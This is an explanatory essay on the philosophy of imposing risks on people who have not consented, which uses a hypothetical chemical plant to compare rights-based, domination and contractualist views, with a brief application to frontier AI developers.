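# Accepting risk on behalf of people who have not consented to it

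## What does it mean to accept a risk that other people will bear?

Companies, regulators and governments often decide that a danger that may kill other people is low enough to accept. The ethics of risk is the branch of philosophy concerned with when such decisions are right and who may make them. It belongs to a wider field of risk studies that has developed since the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Many examples in the ethics of risk come from traffic, factories and nuclear power.

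A hypothetical chemical plant stores a toxic gas at the edge of a town. Its owner lives in another city and takes the profits. About 10,000 people live nearby, and a large leak would kill roughly 200 of them. Engineers have fitted double valves and gas alarms, and they estimate that, with these safeguards, the chance of a large leak is 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant's manager reads the estimate and signs the order to start production.

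Running the plant is a risk imposition, an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm. This is true even if the plant never leaks. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) counts merely making a bad outcome more likely for someone else as imposing a risk. The chance of a leak that remains after the valves and alarms is the residual risk. The manager's signature is an act of risk acceptance, a decision to go ahead despite a known residual risk.

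Everyone the gas could kill is a risk-bearer, including the operators on the night shift. The townspeople are also third parties, because they don't run the plant and didn't agree to take part in it. Rules written for participants can miss third parties. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* gives the example of American medical research, where federal regulations require researchers to minimize risks to their subjects but do not mention anyone else, such as other people living in a home where a study takes place.

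The word "accept" is used both for a climber who risks a fall and for the manager who takes a risk that the town will bear. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that risks do not simply exist, since people take them, run them or impose them on others. It therefore matters morally whether someone risks their own life or another person's to earn a fortune.

### What "risk" refers to

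Arguments about risk are confusing partly because the word has several meanings. Hansson lists five technical ones, and four of them fit the plant directly. "The risk" can mean the leak, the stored gas that might cause it, the probability of 1 in 100,000, or the expected number of deaths. This last figure is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, so 200 deaths times 1 in 100,000 gives 0.002 deaths a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this last meaning to an influential 1975 American study of reactor safety, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

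An expected number of deaths is useful for comparing dangers, but it leaves out who would die. Suppose the plant's workshop has a metal press that kills its operator on average once every 500 years. That is 0.002 expected deaths a year, the same as for the gas, even though the press endangers one person who took the job and the gas endangers thousands who did not.

Hansson's fifth meaning of "risk" concerns how much the decision-maker knows. In decision theory, a choice is "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or known only roughly. Engineers can tell the failure rate of an old type of valve from long experience, but for a new type they have only expert estimates, which need constant revision. Strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and anyone who adopts a figure like 1 in 100,000 has chosen to simplify.

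### Who decides, who gains and who is in danger

Hansson and a fellow philosopher, Hermansson, devised a model that distinguishes three roles in a case like this. The decision-maker decides whether the activity goes ahead, the beneficiary gains from it, and the risk-exposed would suffer the harm. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) sets out the model and applies it to a new class of small nuclear reactors.

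Seven questions then cover the relations between the roles. Three compare the neighbours with those who profit: how much the neighbours themselves gain from the plant, whether the risks and benefits are split fairly, and whether compensation or redistribution could make the split less unfair. Another three compare the neighbours with the manager: how far the neighbours decide on their own exposure, whether they can get all the relevant information, and whether some of those in danger, such as future generations, cannot be informed or included at all. The remaining question is whether the manager benefits from other people's exposure. None of the seven requires a probability estimate, so they remain usable where the engineers' numbers are poor.

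One person can hold one, two or all three of the roles, which gives seven possibilities. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, calls the roles distinct but compatible, and proposes supplementing ordinary risk analysis by looking for troublesome combinations.

| Roles held | Who this might be at the plant |
|---|---|
| Decides and benefits, but runs no risk | The owner, who sets the safety budget from another city |
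| Runs the risk only | A retired neighbour with no tie to the plant |
| Runs the risk and benefits, but does not decide | A neighbour whose shop serves the plant's workers |
| Benefits only | A distant customer who buys the product |
| Decides only | A salaried inspector who lives elsewhere |
| Decides and runs the risk, but does not benefit | A town councillor who lives nearby and gains nothing from the plant |
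| Holds all three roles | A manager with a bonus and a house by the fence |

The owner counts as a decision-maker here, even though the manager's name is on the order, because whoever sets the budget has a large say in how many valves there will be.

The owner's combination causes the most concern. Suppose a second valve costs a million dollars. An owner who leaves it out keeps the million while the town bears the extra danger, so the owner has a reason to omit a valve that the townspeople would gladly have paid for. Economists call this moral hazard, which *Economic Decisions for Others* explains as one person deciding how much risk to take while another bears the loss if things go badly. Lawsuits and the threat of prison can shift some of that loss back onto the owner, though rarely all of it when many people die.

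*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in rollups, services that process transactions in bulk for the Ethereum blockchain. Rollup operators collect fees while controlling software on which users' money depends. In about 86 percent of 129 projects, the people in control could change that software instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. Ishmaev and colleagues single out two combinations as ethically problematic: deciding and benefiting without bearing a matching share of the danger, and bearing the danger with neither a benefit nor a say. The 86 percent figure describes what operators could do to users. Of the 32 incidents they collected, 19 were outages and similar disruptions in the component that orders transactions, and few involved anything like a hostile change to the software. Unlike the plant's neighbours,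 rollup users had also chosen to use the service.

The shopkeeper's position is less clear. Ishmaev and colleagues accept that someone who bears a risk and also gains from it may be much better off overall, but they still consider the procedure flawed because other people made the decision. When the gain is trivial and the possible loss is huge, the shopkeeper is in hardly a better position than the retired neighbour.

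### When the decision-maker shares the danger

If the manager moved into the house by the fence, a leak would kill the manager's family along with everyone else's, so the manager would have less incentive to skimp on valves. The move would also give the neighbours some evidence about whether the manager believes the engineers' figure. The head of an AI company would be in a similar position in a global catastrophe, since nobody could live far enough away to escape it.

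However, the move does not give the neighbours a say. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers on the same road. Neither has more power than the other and both might die, yet each has risked the other's life without permission. They also discuss the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who holds that someone who wrongfully imposes a risk acts as if he had authority over another person's life. A driver does not gain that authority by risking his own life too.

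People who face identical odds can also reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk. The manager stands to earn a bonus and may like taking risks. The manager's willingness to live by the fence is therefore good evidence of what the manager would accept, but much weaker evidence of what the family next door would accept. Unlike the family, the manager can also call off the start-up on a bad day.

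### Small enough, worth it, and whose decision

Hansson notes that in the dispute over nuclear energy, supporters emphasize how small the risks are, while opponents object to risking a calamity at all. The two sides are partly answering different questions. It helps to separate three: whether the risk is small enough (acceptability), whether the benefits outweigh it (justification), and whether the person who decided was entitled to decide for the others (legitimacy).

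The first consideration is the size of the risk. By the engineers' figures, a resident who lives in the town for 80 years has about a 1 in 62,500 chance of dying in a leak. Hansson reports that the most common proposed limits, below which a lethal risk is of little concern, are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. The plant's risk would therefore exceed both common limits but meet the most lenient one. Hansson adds that these limits reflect what people do accept, which is not the same as what is acceptable.

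Now suppose better valves cut the danger a hundredfold, so that the plant meets every one of those limits, and it makes only a scented lamp oil that sells at a loss. The risk is small, but no benefit outweighs it. Or suppose the plant is the region's only source of chlorine for drinking water and saves hundreds of lives a year, while a corroded tank gives each person on the nearest street a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a leak. The total benefits outweigh the risk, but the risk to people on that street far exceeds all the usual limits.

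Saying that benefits "outweigh" a risk can mean that they do so for society as a whole or for the people who bear the risk. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole exceed the health risks it creates. Its neighbours bear all of those risks but receive only a small share of the benefits, so the factory may well not be worth it for them.

A decision to accept a risk for others can be illegitimate even when everything else is in order. Suppose the plant is very safe, the neighbours gain a great deal from it, and the town council, which has the legal power to refuse, will vote on the start-up tomorrow. If the manager starts production tonight, the gas is no more dangerous than it would have been after a vote in favour, but the neighbours still have a complaint, because the decision belonged to the council. Conversely, a council with every right to decide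 may hold open hearings and still decide badly, by approving a plant on an estimate that turns out to be a thousand times too low.

Imposing a risk can be legal without being legitimate. Maheshwari and Nyholm recount the trials of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 slashed tires and threw rocks at the vehicles. The state had welcomed the companies with light regulation, and no rule required anyone to consult the people who used the streets. After a car nearly hit her son, one mother said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Residents also worried about safety, but her objection would still apply if the cars were proven safer than human drivers.

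A full account of a risk's size and benefits can leave out who has the standing to accept it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems (2022)*, which sets out how to build an ethical case for systems such as driverless taxis, lists grounds on which a residual risk might be justifiable: it is comparatively small and improbable, the risk-bearers benefit from the system, or the benefits are overriding. These grounds concern whether the risk is acceptable and justified, and someone could establish all of them without mentioning who decided. In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker addresses standing directly with a proposed Participation Principle, which requires that the people affected by a decision's risky outcomes take part in making it.

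### Kinds of consent

The most obvious way for the manager to gain standing is for the people in danger to agree. But "consent" can mean different things. Informed consent is agreement by someone who understands the risk and is free to refuse, as when an operator reads the hazard file and takes the job despite having another offer. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct, as when a family stays in its house after the plant opens and raises no objection. Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree if they were asked and reasoned well, as when the owner argues that any sensible resident would accept so small a risk in exchange for clean water.

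Only the operator has actually agreed to the risk. The family may have stayed because nobody would buy the house, and the owner's argument could be sound even if every resident had voted against the plant. Whether a whole population can consent in any of these ways is disputed.

### Why frontier AI raises the question

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Building or releasing such a model may carry a global catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm to people across the world, up to human extinction. If it does, the company's leaders hold all three roles at once, like the manager by the fence, and nearly everyone else alive is a third party. The leaders also have nothing like the valve-maker's failure records, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened.

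Experts think AI risks generally fall most heavily on people outside the AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* asked 272 specialists how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to a range of AI risks. They judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and the firms that supply computing power and data the least. However, they judged that those suppliers were not well protected from a few risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities in AI models.

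## Do people have a right not to be put at risk without their agreement?

The people who live near the chemical plant have a right that its manager not kill them with gas. It is much less clear whether they have a right not to be exposed to the risk of a fatal leak, which the engineers put at about a 1 in 5 million chance a year for each of them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm must be for imposing that risk to violate no right. He had no answer, and he thought that risky actions pose serious problems for any theory of natural rights, the rights people hold whatever the law says.

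In this debate, a right is a strong moral constraint on what other people may do. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, starts from a case that makes a right against risk attractive. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because it never turns into harm. Yet no amount of amusement for the man could justify the act, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop it, and the state could punish him for it. Smith treats these as signs that the man infringed a right. Since the neighbour came to no harm, the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself.

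### The paralysis problem

The difficulty is that a right against all risk seems to forbid ordinary life. The argument has six steps:

1. People have a right that others not kill or injure them.
2. They therefore also have a right that others not expose them to a risk of death or injury without their agreement.
3. Almost everything people do creates some such risk. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and a toaster might start a fire that kills the family next door.
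4. Nobody gets agreement from everyone they endanger, and nobody could, because a driver cannot know in advance whom the car might hit.
5. Violating a right is always wrong.
6. Driving and making toast are therefore always wrong.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the steps must be false. Step 2 has some force because, as Steigleder (2012) explains in *Risk and Rights*, if everyone has a duty not to take a person's life, they can hardly be free to risk it as they please. But he also points out that people can usually avoid harming each other, whereas avoiding every risk would take away much of the freedom of action they also have a right to.

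In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They argue that because everyday acts have large, unforeseeable long-run effects, the usual moral constraints on doing harm seem to imply that people should do as little as possible.

### Can a threshold solve it?

The simplest repair is to limit step 2 to risks above a certain size. Making toast would then infringe nobody's rights, while Russian roulette with an ordinary revolver would. McCarthy (1997) reports in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considered and rejected this repair.

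It is hard to draw a principled line between risks that violate a right and risks that don't. Nozick considered a cutoff based on expected harm and asked where to set it. A natural choice is the smallest certain harm that violates a right, but in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny does that. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A 1 in a billion chance of death then has an expected loss of one cent. If taking a cent violates a right, so does imposing a 1 in a billion chance of death, and the rule would again forbid most ordinary activity.

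Someone would also need the authority to choose the number. Regulators set numerical limits for hazardous plants, but natural rights are supposed to exist before there are any regulators. Nozick was writing about a state of nature, where there is no government and no central body is entitled to make such decisions.

Small risks also add up. Suppose the threshold is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 500,000, and fifty factories around a town each expose a resident to a chance of 1 in 600,000. No single factory infringes the resident's rights, although together they create a risk of about 1 in 12,000 a year. Nozick saw that banning every factory would be too strict, since a few of them would do no harm. But deciding which ones may stay, or taxing them all, again requires a central authority.

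A threshold also lets people avoid infringing rights by spreading a risk thinly. In a case that Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between these two figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river has a nearly two in three chance of harming someone.

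The probability of harm depends on how one describes the people at risk. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, Placani and Broadhead attribute this to the reference class problem, in which the same event belongs to many classes and its probability can differ between them. A resident of the street by the plant's fence may be above the threshold as a member of that street and below it as a member of the town. Oberdiek proposes using the gravest description, so that a mining company must consider the danger to its miners rather than the average danger to everyone in coal country. This proposal does not settle whether the company must then use the even higher figure for inattentive miners, or for miners who are already ill, a question Simons (2018) raises in *The Morality of Risking*, a review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*.

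### Overriding the right

Thomson's work suggests a different repair, which is to drop step 5. McCarthy gives the example of someone who falls suddenly ill and will die without a drug that a neighbour, away on holiday, has plenty of. The sick person may take what is needed but must compensate the neighbour afterwards. Thomson holds that compensation is owed because taking the drug infringed the neighbour's property right, even though it was permissible. She reserves the word "violation" for infringements that are also wrong. Roughly, an infringement is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder.

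Thomson did not extend this to every risk, partly because she was reluctant to say that trivial acts infringe rights. McCarthy argues that people do have a right against all risks, however small, and that the good needed to justify an infringement grows with the burden. He measures the burden by expected harm, so a 1 percent chance of a 100-unit harm counts the same as a certain 1-unit harm. On his view, the pleasure of a drive in the country justifies its tiny risk to people along the road. Speeding is normally not justified, but it may be when a critically injured passenger needs a hospital. Dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights and dumping it in the pond infringes only one, so there is no longer an advantage in spreading the risk across more people.

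McCarthy also says that, other things being equal, anyone about to infringe a right should seek consent first, even if the benefits would justify going ahead without it. This duty lapses when asking would be too burdensome, as it often is when the people at risk are numerous or hard to identify. A driver therefore need not ask every pedestrian. The chemical plant's manager has a weaker excuse for not asking, because the 10,000 neighbours have known addresses and a town council.

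Critics say this trivializes rights. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, a wish for toast is enough to override them, and Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little. McCarthy replies that the discomfort may be left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute. He also suspects that people take risks to others too lightly, including very small risks to very large numbers of people.

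Russian roulette is harder for McCarthy to explain. Suppose a man gets the same pleasure from a Sunday drive as from playing Russian roulette on someone with a gun that has one bullet in a million chambers, and the chance of death is the same. Only the game seems wrong. McCarthy suggests this is because the player intends to impose a risk, while the driver only foresees one. Smith answers with a man who plays the game only because his toaster is broken and someone has offered him toast for playing. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better.

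Smith's own solution keeps a threshold but bases it on how much explanation a death would need, not on how probable the death is. If the bullet kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast kills a neighbour, something unusual must have happened, such as a wiring fault combined with a failure to raise the alarm. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs such an explanation, and holds that people have a right against acts that could kill them without anything abnormal happening. The number of empty chambers therefore doesn't affect whether the game infringes a right.

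This test separates the game from the toaster, but it can give a surprising answer about the river. Suppose high fences and trespass laws keep people away from the water, so that any poisoning would need a special explanation. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical there may then infringe nobody's rights, even if the chance that someone will be harmed is still nearly two in three. A well-guarded chemical plant would probably pass the same test, since a leak would happen only if several safeguards failed. This is a reason to doubt that abnormality is all that matters when an accident could kill hundreds.

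### Paying for the risk

Nozick saw three ways to treat a risky activity. A society can ban it, permit it if whoever imposes the risk compensates the people harmed, or permit it if they compensate everyone endangered. If each death is valued at $10 million, the plant's owner would owe each neighbour about $2 a year for the risk, or $20,000 a year in total. Compensation for a leak that killed 200 people would be $2 billion.

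Nozick thought the fairest arrangement was to pay everyone put in danger, but calculating and collecting such payments for every factory and car journey would be enormously expensive. Paying only the victims is cheaper, but those who die can't receive the money. As a partial remedy, Nozick imagined residents selling, while alive, the right to whatever their estates would receive. The law must also decide whether an owner without $2 billion or insurance may operate. Allowing it exposes the neighbours to harm the owner can't pay for, while forbidding it takes away a freedom that might never have hurt anyone.

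Another difficulty for McCarthy's account is that he ties infringements closely to duties of compensation, but accepts that people very rarely owe anything for a risk that came to nothing. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) argues that both the threshold and the idea that every infringement creates a duty to compensate face significant practical problems. Holm concludes that without an adequate account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk.

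That conclusion is most damaging if the right is meant to determine on its own which risks people may impose. A more modest right would only require people to justify the risks they impose. Steigleder proposes a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons", together with a limited right to do things that endanger others. He concedes that no such principle will settle every case. Hansson likewise allows other considerations to override the right. On either view, the right entitles the neighbours to a reason from the plant's manager, but it does not determine which reasons are good enough.

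### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing?

Even if the plant runs for forty years without a leak, the neighbours might complain that it made them afraid. Nozick observed that people fear some acts even when they know they will be fully compensated. Someone who learned that a stranger might break their arm and then pay them $500 more than the injury was worth would still be afraid. But fear cannot be the only basis for complaint, because the sleeper in the roulette case felt none.

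The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder summarizes, denied that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose a toxin in a factory's air makes a quarter of the men who breathe it seriously ill. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the bodily traits that make the toxin dangerous or lacks them. The 25 percent figure describes the group and the observer's ignorance, not a further effect on any one man, so the men without the traits are not harmed. Perry still thought that imposing the risk could infringe their rights, because people have a further interest in others not endangering their health and safety.

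Perry later modified this view. A toxin might leave a hidden change in the body that raises the individual's risk of a later illness. Claire Finkelstein goes further and distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". Steigleder finds this plausible for the passengers of an airliner that takes off with a known defect, because each is already worse off in the air, even if the plane lands safely.

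Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, accepts only the narrower claim that a pure risk harms people when it has harmful consequences for them, such as distress. But Adriana Placani argues that deliberately putting someone at risk without consent can both wrong and harm that person. The dispute depends partly on what counts as harm. Placani and Broadhead note that critics fault a popular definition of harm, a setback to someone's interests, for explaining one unclear idea with another.

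Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risk is not a harm, but argues that the wrong in imposing it is that it reduces people's autonomy by taking away safe options. A hidden trap makes it unsafe for a walker to step in a certain place, even if the walker never goes there. In the same way, a drunk driver takes away some of the moves that other motorists could safely have made, whether or not they notice.

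Simons doubts that people object to being put at risk because they lose options. He imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient, where it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The sponge makes none of the patient's choices less safe than the others, but the patient plainly has a complaint. Simons also compares a gun that will kill someone only if they sit still with a device that will kill them only if they move. The device closes off far more options, but the gun is worse for someone who means to stay seated. The chemical plant resembles the gun because it makes staying at home less safe.

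Steigleder's pistol case suggests that the wrong does not depend on any real loss. A man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at a companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so there was never any danger. He still should not have done it, because a reasonable person in his position would have had to assume that the gun might fire. If that is right, a plant manager who ignores a worrying inspection report does wrong even if the valves turn out to be sound.

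### Being at someone else's mercy

Domination accounts hold that the wrong of imposing a risk lies in the relationship between the person who imposes it and the person who bears it. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy in which freedom means not living under another person's unchecked power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to Rome, where a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because even a kind master who never interfered could change his mind.

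Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this to risk. In their view, imposing a risk is dominating when it makes someone's safety depend on another person's will, or when it exercises arbitrary power over that person's safe options. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot control it and its holder can use it at will and without penalty. In one of their examples, from March 2020, janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained that contractors had sent them to clean rooms without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used the rooms. Amazon, meanwhile, had kept its technology and finance staff informed and protected. Even a janitor who stayed healthy had a complaint, since the employer could do the same again and the janitor might lose the job for refusing.

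This helps to explain why people can object to a risk even when harm is unlikely. If the chemical plant's neighbours can see its inspection reports, sue its owner and vote down its start-up through their council, the manager's power over them is limited. Without these powers, they depend on the manager's goodwill, even if a leak is no more likely. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that people may remain dominated even after being compensated, and recommend giving them a part in the decision and effective ways to challenge it.

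Exploitation is a related complaint. *Imposing Risks*, an article on the relational side of risk, treats it as a separate defect, in which someone takes unfair advantage of another person's vulnerability. An employer who gives the most dangerous shifts to workers who cannot afford to quit might be guilty of both.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, apply the domination account to driverless taxis. The passengers depend on the company that developed the car, but they chose to ride and the company is accountable to them, so it does not dominate them. Other road users made no such choice, and all they can do to keep the cars off their streets is campaign for a ban. The company alone decides how the cars behave within the limits of traffic law.

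Douglas and colleagues think laws can prevent this kind of dependence from becoming domination, and so can a developer's own duties to reduce risks and answer for its decisions. Laws are the more convincing remedy, because a developer that meets its duties only by choice is in much the same position as the kind master. The duties limit its power only if someone else can enforce them.

The main objection is that the account condemns too much. People who throw a frisbee in a park put strangers at slight risk without asking, and drivers depend on one another's choices all the time. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits of such activities often outweigh any domination involved, but that the benefits in the janitors' case do not. But they also write that imposing a risk is likely to be impermissible, whatever its benefits, if it establishes a dominating relationship. It is hard to hold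 both positions without a way to tell mild from serious domination.

Domination comes in degrees, depending on how important the threatened options are and how reliably safeguards protect them. Drivers need licences, face prosecution and run much the same risks as everyone else on the road, so they have little power over one another. The janitors' employer faced few such checks. This makes it easy to excuse the frisbee players, but it doesn't settle exactly when a regulated company has too much power over its neighbours.

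The account also leaves out some of the people put at risk. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The editing exposed them to a risk of cancer and other disorders. Maheshwari and Nyholm acknowledge that Pettit's idea of freedom concerns relations among adults and does not obviously explain why this was wrong. They suggest that risking another's life can be wrong for several reasons, including a failure of care. The same problem arises for infants who live beside a chemical plant, because a vote in the town council would not give them any control over the manager.

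## What can justify a risk that nobody agreed to?

Even without having asked the neighbours first, the chemical plant's manager could try to justify the risk to them by arguing that the plant does more good than harm overall, or that they impose similar risks on other people. The manager could also argue that the plant belongs to a fair system of risks that leaves each neighbour better off, or that it operates under a principle nobody could reasonably reject.

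### More good than harm overall

On the simplest view, people may impose a risk when its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. If a death is valued at $10 million, the gas at the plant carries an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and the manager may run the plant if its benefits exceed that loss plus its other costs. Cost-benefit analysis works this way, usually giving every life the same weight. Defenders such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that it also corrects common mistakes about how dangerous things are.

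The main objection to adding up gains and losses is that a large enough total can justify sacrificing anyone. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. If the audience is large enough, its total annoyance outweighs his pain, so adding up favours leaving him there, even though no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones would suffer. Similarly, a company could defend a corroded gas tank beside one street by pointing to small savings for millions of customers.

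Judging risks without adding up benefits and harms across people is harder than it looks. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that Scanlon would rescue Jones but would also let a company build new transmission towers to improve reception, although some of the builders will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon allows the construction only if the company takes adequate precautions and the builders consent. But Fried argues that the problem extends to nearly all useful activities, including those that endanger people who never consented. Freedom to act conflicts with freedom from expected harm, so any workable rule must sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. If so, the case of Jones shows that totals can mislead, but it doesn't provide another way to decide which risks are justified.

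### Risks that people impose on each other

In a 1972 article on accident law, the American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that people must accept risks of the same kind and size as those they impose, but that anyone who imposes a greater or different risk should pay for the harm it causes. Two careful drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally and in the same way, but a pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no similar risk to the pilot.

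Fletcher's theory was mainly about who should pay after an accident. As Fried notes, whether someone may take the risk at all is a separate question. If the theory is extended to that question, it explains why drivers and frisbee players need not ask strangers for permission. Each person gives up a little safety and gets a similar freedom in return.

However, it does almost nothing to help the plant's manager justify the risk. The neighbours do not store toxic gas, and their cars and toasters create risks of a different kind and size. Most industrial risks are one-sided like this. Equal exposure is also not enough to make a risk acceptable, as the example of two drunk drivers on the same road showed. If two towns each stored toxic gas beside the other, they would face equal risks, but both might be safer and happier without the gas.

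### A fair system of risks

Hansson proposes a broader exchange. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

Under this criterion, the risks people exchange need not match. A family might bear risk from the chemical plant while the plant's workers bear risk from the family's haulage business, and all benefit from clean water and delivered goods. But gains to other people can't make up for a bad deal for the family. The polluting Swedish factory would therefore fail the criterion unless its owner made the arrangement better for the neighbours or the neighbours gained enough from the rest of the system.

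It is hard to decide how much the system includes. If it consists only of the plant, a retired neighbour who gains nothing from it could have it closed. If it includes all of industrial society, nearly everyone is better off than they would be without it, and even a carelessly run plant might qualify. Hansson could answer that the system should be compared with the best feasible one, which would use the same chlorine with better valves. This answer rules out carelessness but does not address people who take little part in the system. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He gains nothing from air travel but bears a small risk of being hit by falling debris.

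It is also unclear when to measure a person's advantage. A resident may have excellent prospects under the system before a leak, then die in the leak. Contractualists, who defend the last of the four justifications, disagree about whether the earlier prospects or the actual outcome matters.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Under Scanlon's contractualism, people should act in ways they could justify to each person affected. An act is wrong if it breaks principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a million television viewers cannot combine their complaints against rescuing Jones. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle for imposing a burden if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on someone else. Jones's complaint is therefore stronger than any viewer's.

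This test is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the outcome, so they give a possible death less weight the less likely it is. Ex post contractualists look at the foreseeable outcome, so they count an expected victim's death in full even if nobody yet knows who the victim will be.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case quoted in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The safer vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The riskier one gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) assigns illustrative values: 10 for a life in full health, 8 for a life with a paralysed leg and 0 for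 death. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child, and the safer one 8.

A doctor who cared only about one child would choose the riskier vaccine. Frick argues that the same reasoning applies to every child, so the doctor can justify this choice to all of them, even though about 1,000 will probably die. Ex post contractualists compare the death of one of those children with the paralysis of another, so they must choose the vaccine that paralyses a million children. Suikkanen considers this a serious problem for their view. They could reply that the doctor's choice can be reasonable when made and still turn out to wrong a child who dies.

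The ex ante view has its own awkward results. Scanlon worried about a rule that picks a few people at random for painful medical experiments against their will. Such a rule might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would probably benefit from the research and escape the experiments. Frick responds that an acceptable principle must be justifiable at every stage, including when researchers force an unwilling person into an experiment.

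Fried doubts that this kind of response is stable. She discusses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a town lets its ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm accepts that policy. But even if braking for a pedestrian would lead to five patients' deaths, she would not let the town commit its drivers in advance never to brake. Fried objects that the pedestrian's death then counts differently depending on when somebody learns who will die.

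More generally, Fried argues that the ex ante view "proves too little". When people face similar risks and hope for similar benefits, the choice that gives each person the best prospects is roughly the one with the best total, so the ex ante view allows much the same risks as adding up everyone's benefits and harms. Fried argues that the ex post view, in contrast, "proves too much". Under that view, anyone whom an activity will kill has a veto over it. The philosopher John Broome called the result moral gridlock, and it closely resembles the paralysis that could result from a right against all risk.

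### A town of one million

An example shows how far apart the views are. Suppose a town of one million people adds a chemical to its water without asking the residents. The chemical spares each resident a week of stomach illness but also gives each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

The deaths could happen in two ways. In the first, the chemical occasionally causes a fatal reaction, and each resident's risk is independent of everyone else's. Each resident has a 0.999999 chance of surviving, so the chance that all one million survive is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one death is therefore about 63 percent, of at least two about 26 percent, and of at least three about 8 percent.

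Alternatively, the chemical might be harmless unless the supplier delivers a contaminated batch, which would kill the whole town. The risks are then perfectly correlated. There is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one in both versions.

| View | Independent risks | Perfectly correlated risks | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
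| More good than harm overall | Allowed if a million weeks of illness outweigh one death | Allowed on the same condition | No, unless losing the town counts as an extra harm |
| Fletcher's reciprocity | No objection if residents share the risk equally | No objection, for the same reason | No |
| Hansson's equitable system | Allowed if each resident gains on balance | Allowed on the same condition | No, if "gain" refers to prospects |
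| Ex ante contractualism | Allowed if the tiny risk is worth it to each resident | Allowed on the same condition | No |
| Ex post contractualism | Forbidden if a death is foreseeable | Probably allowed | Yes |

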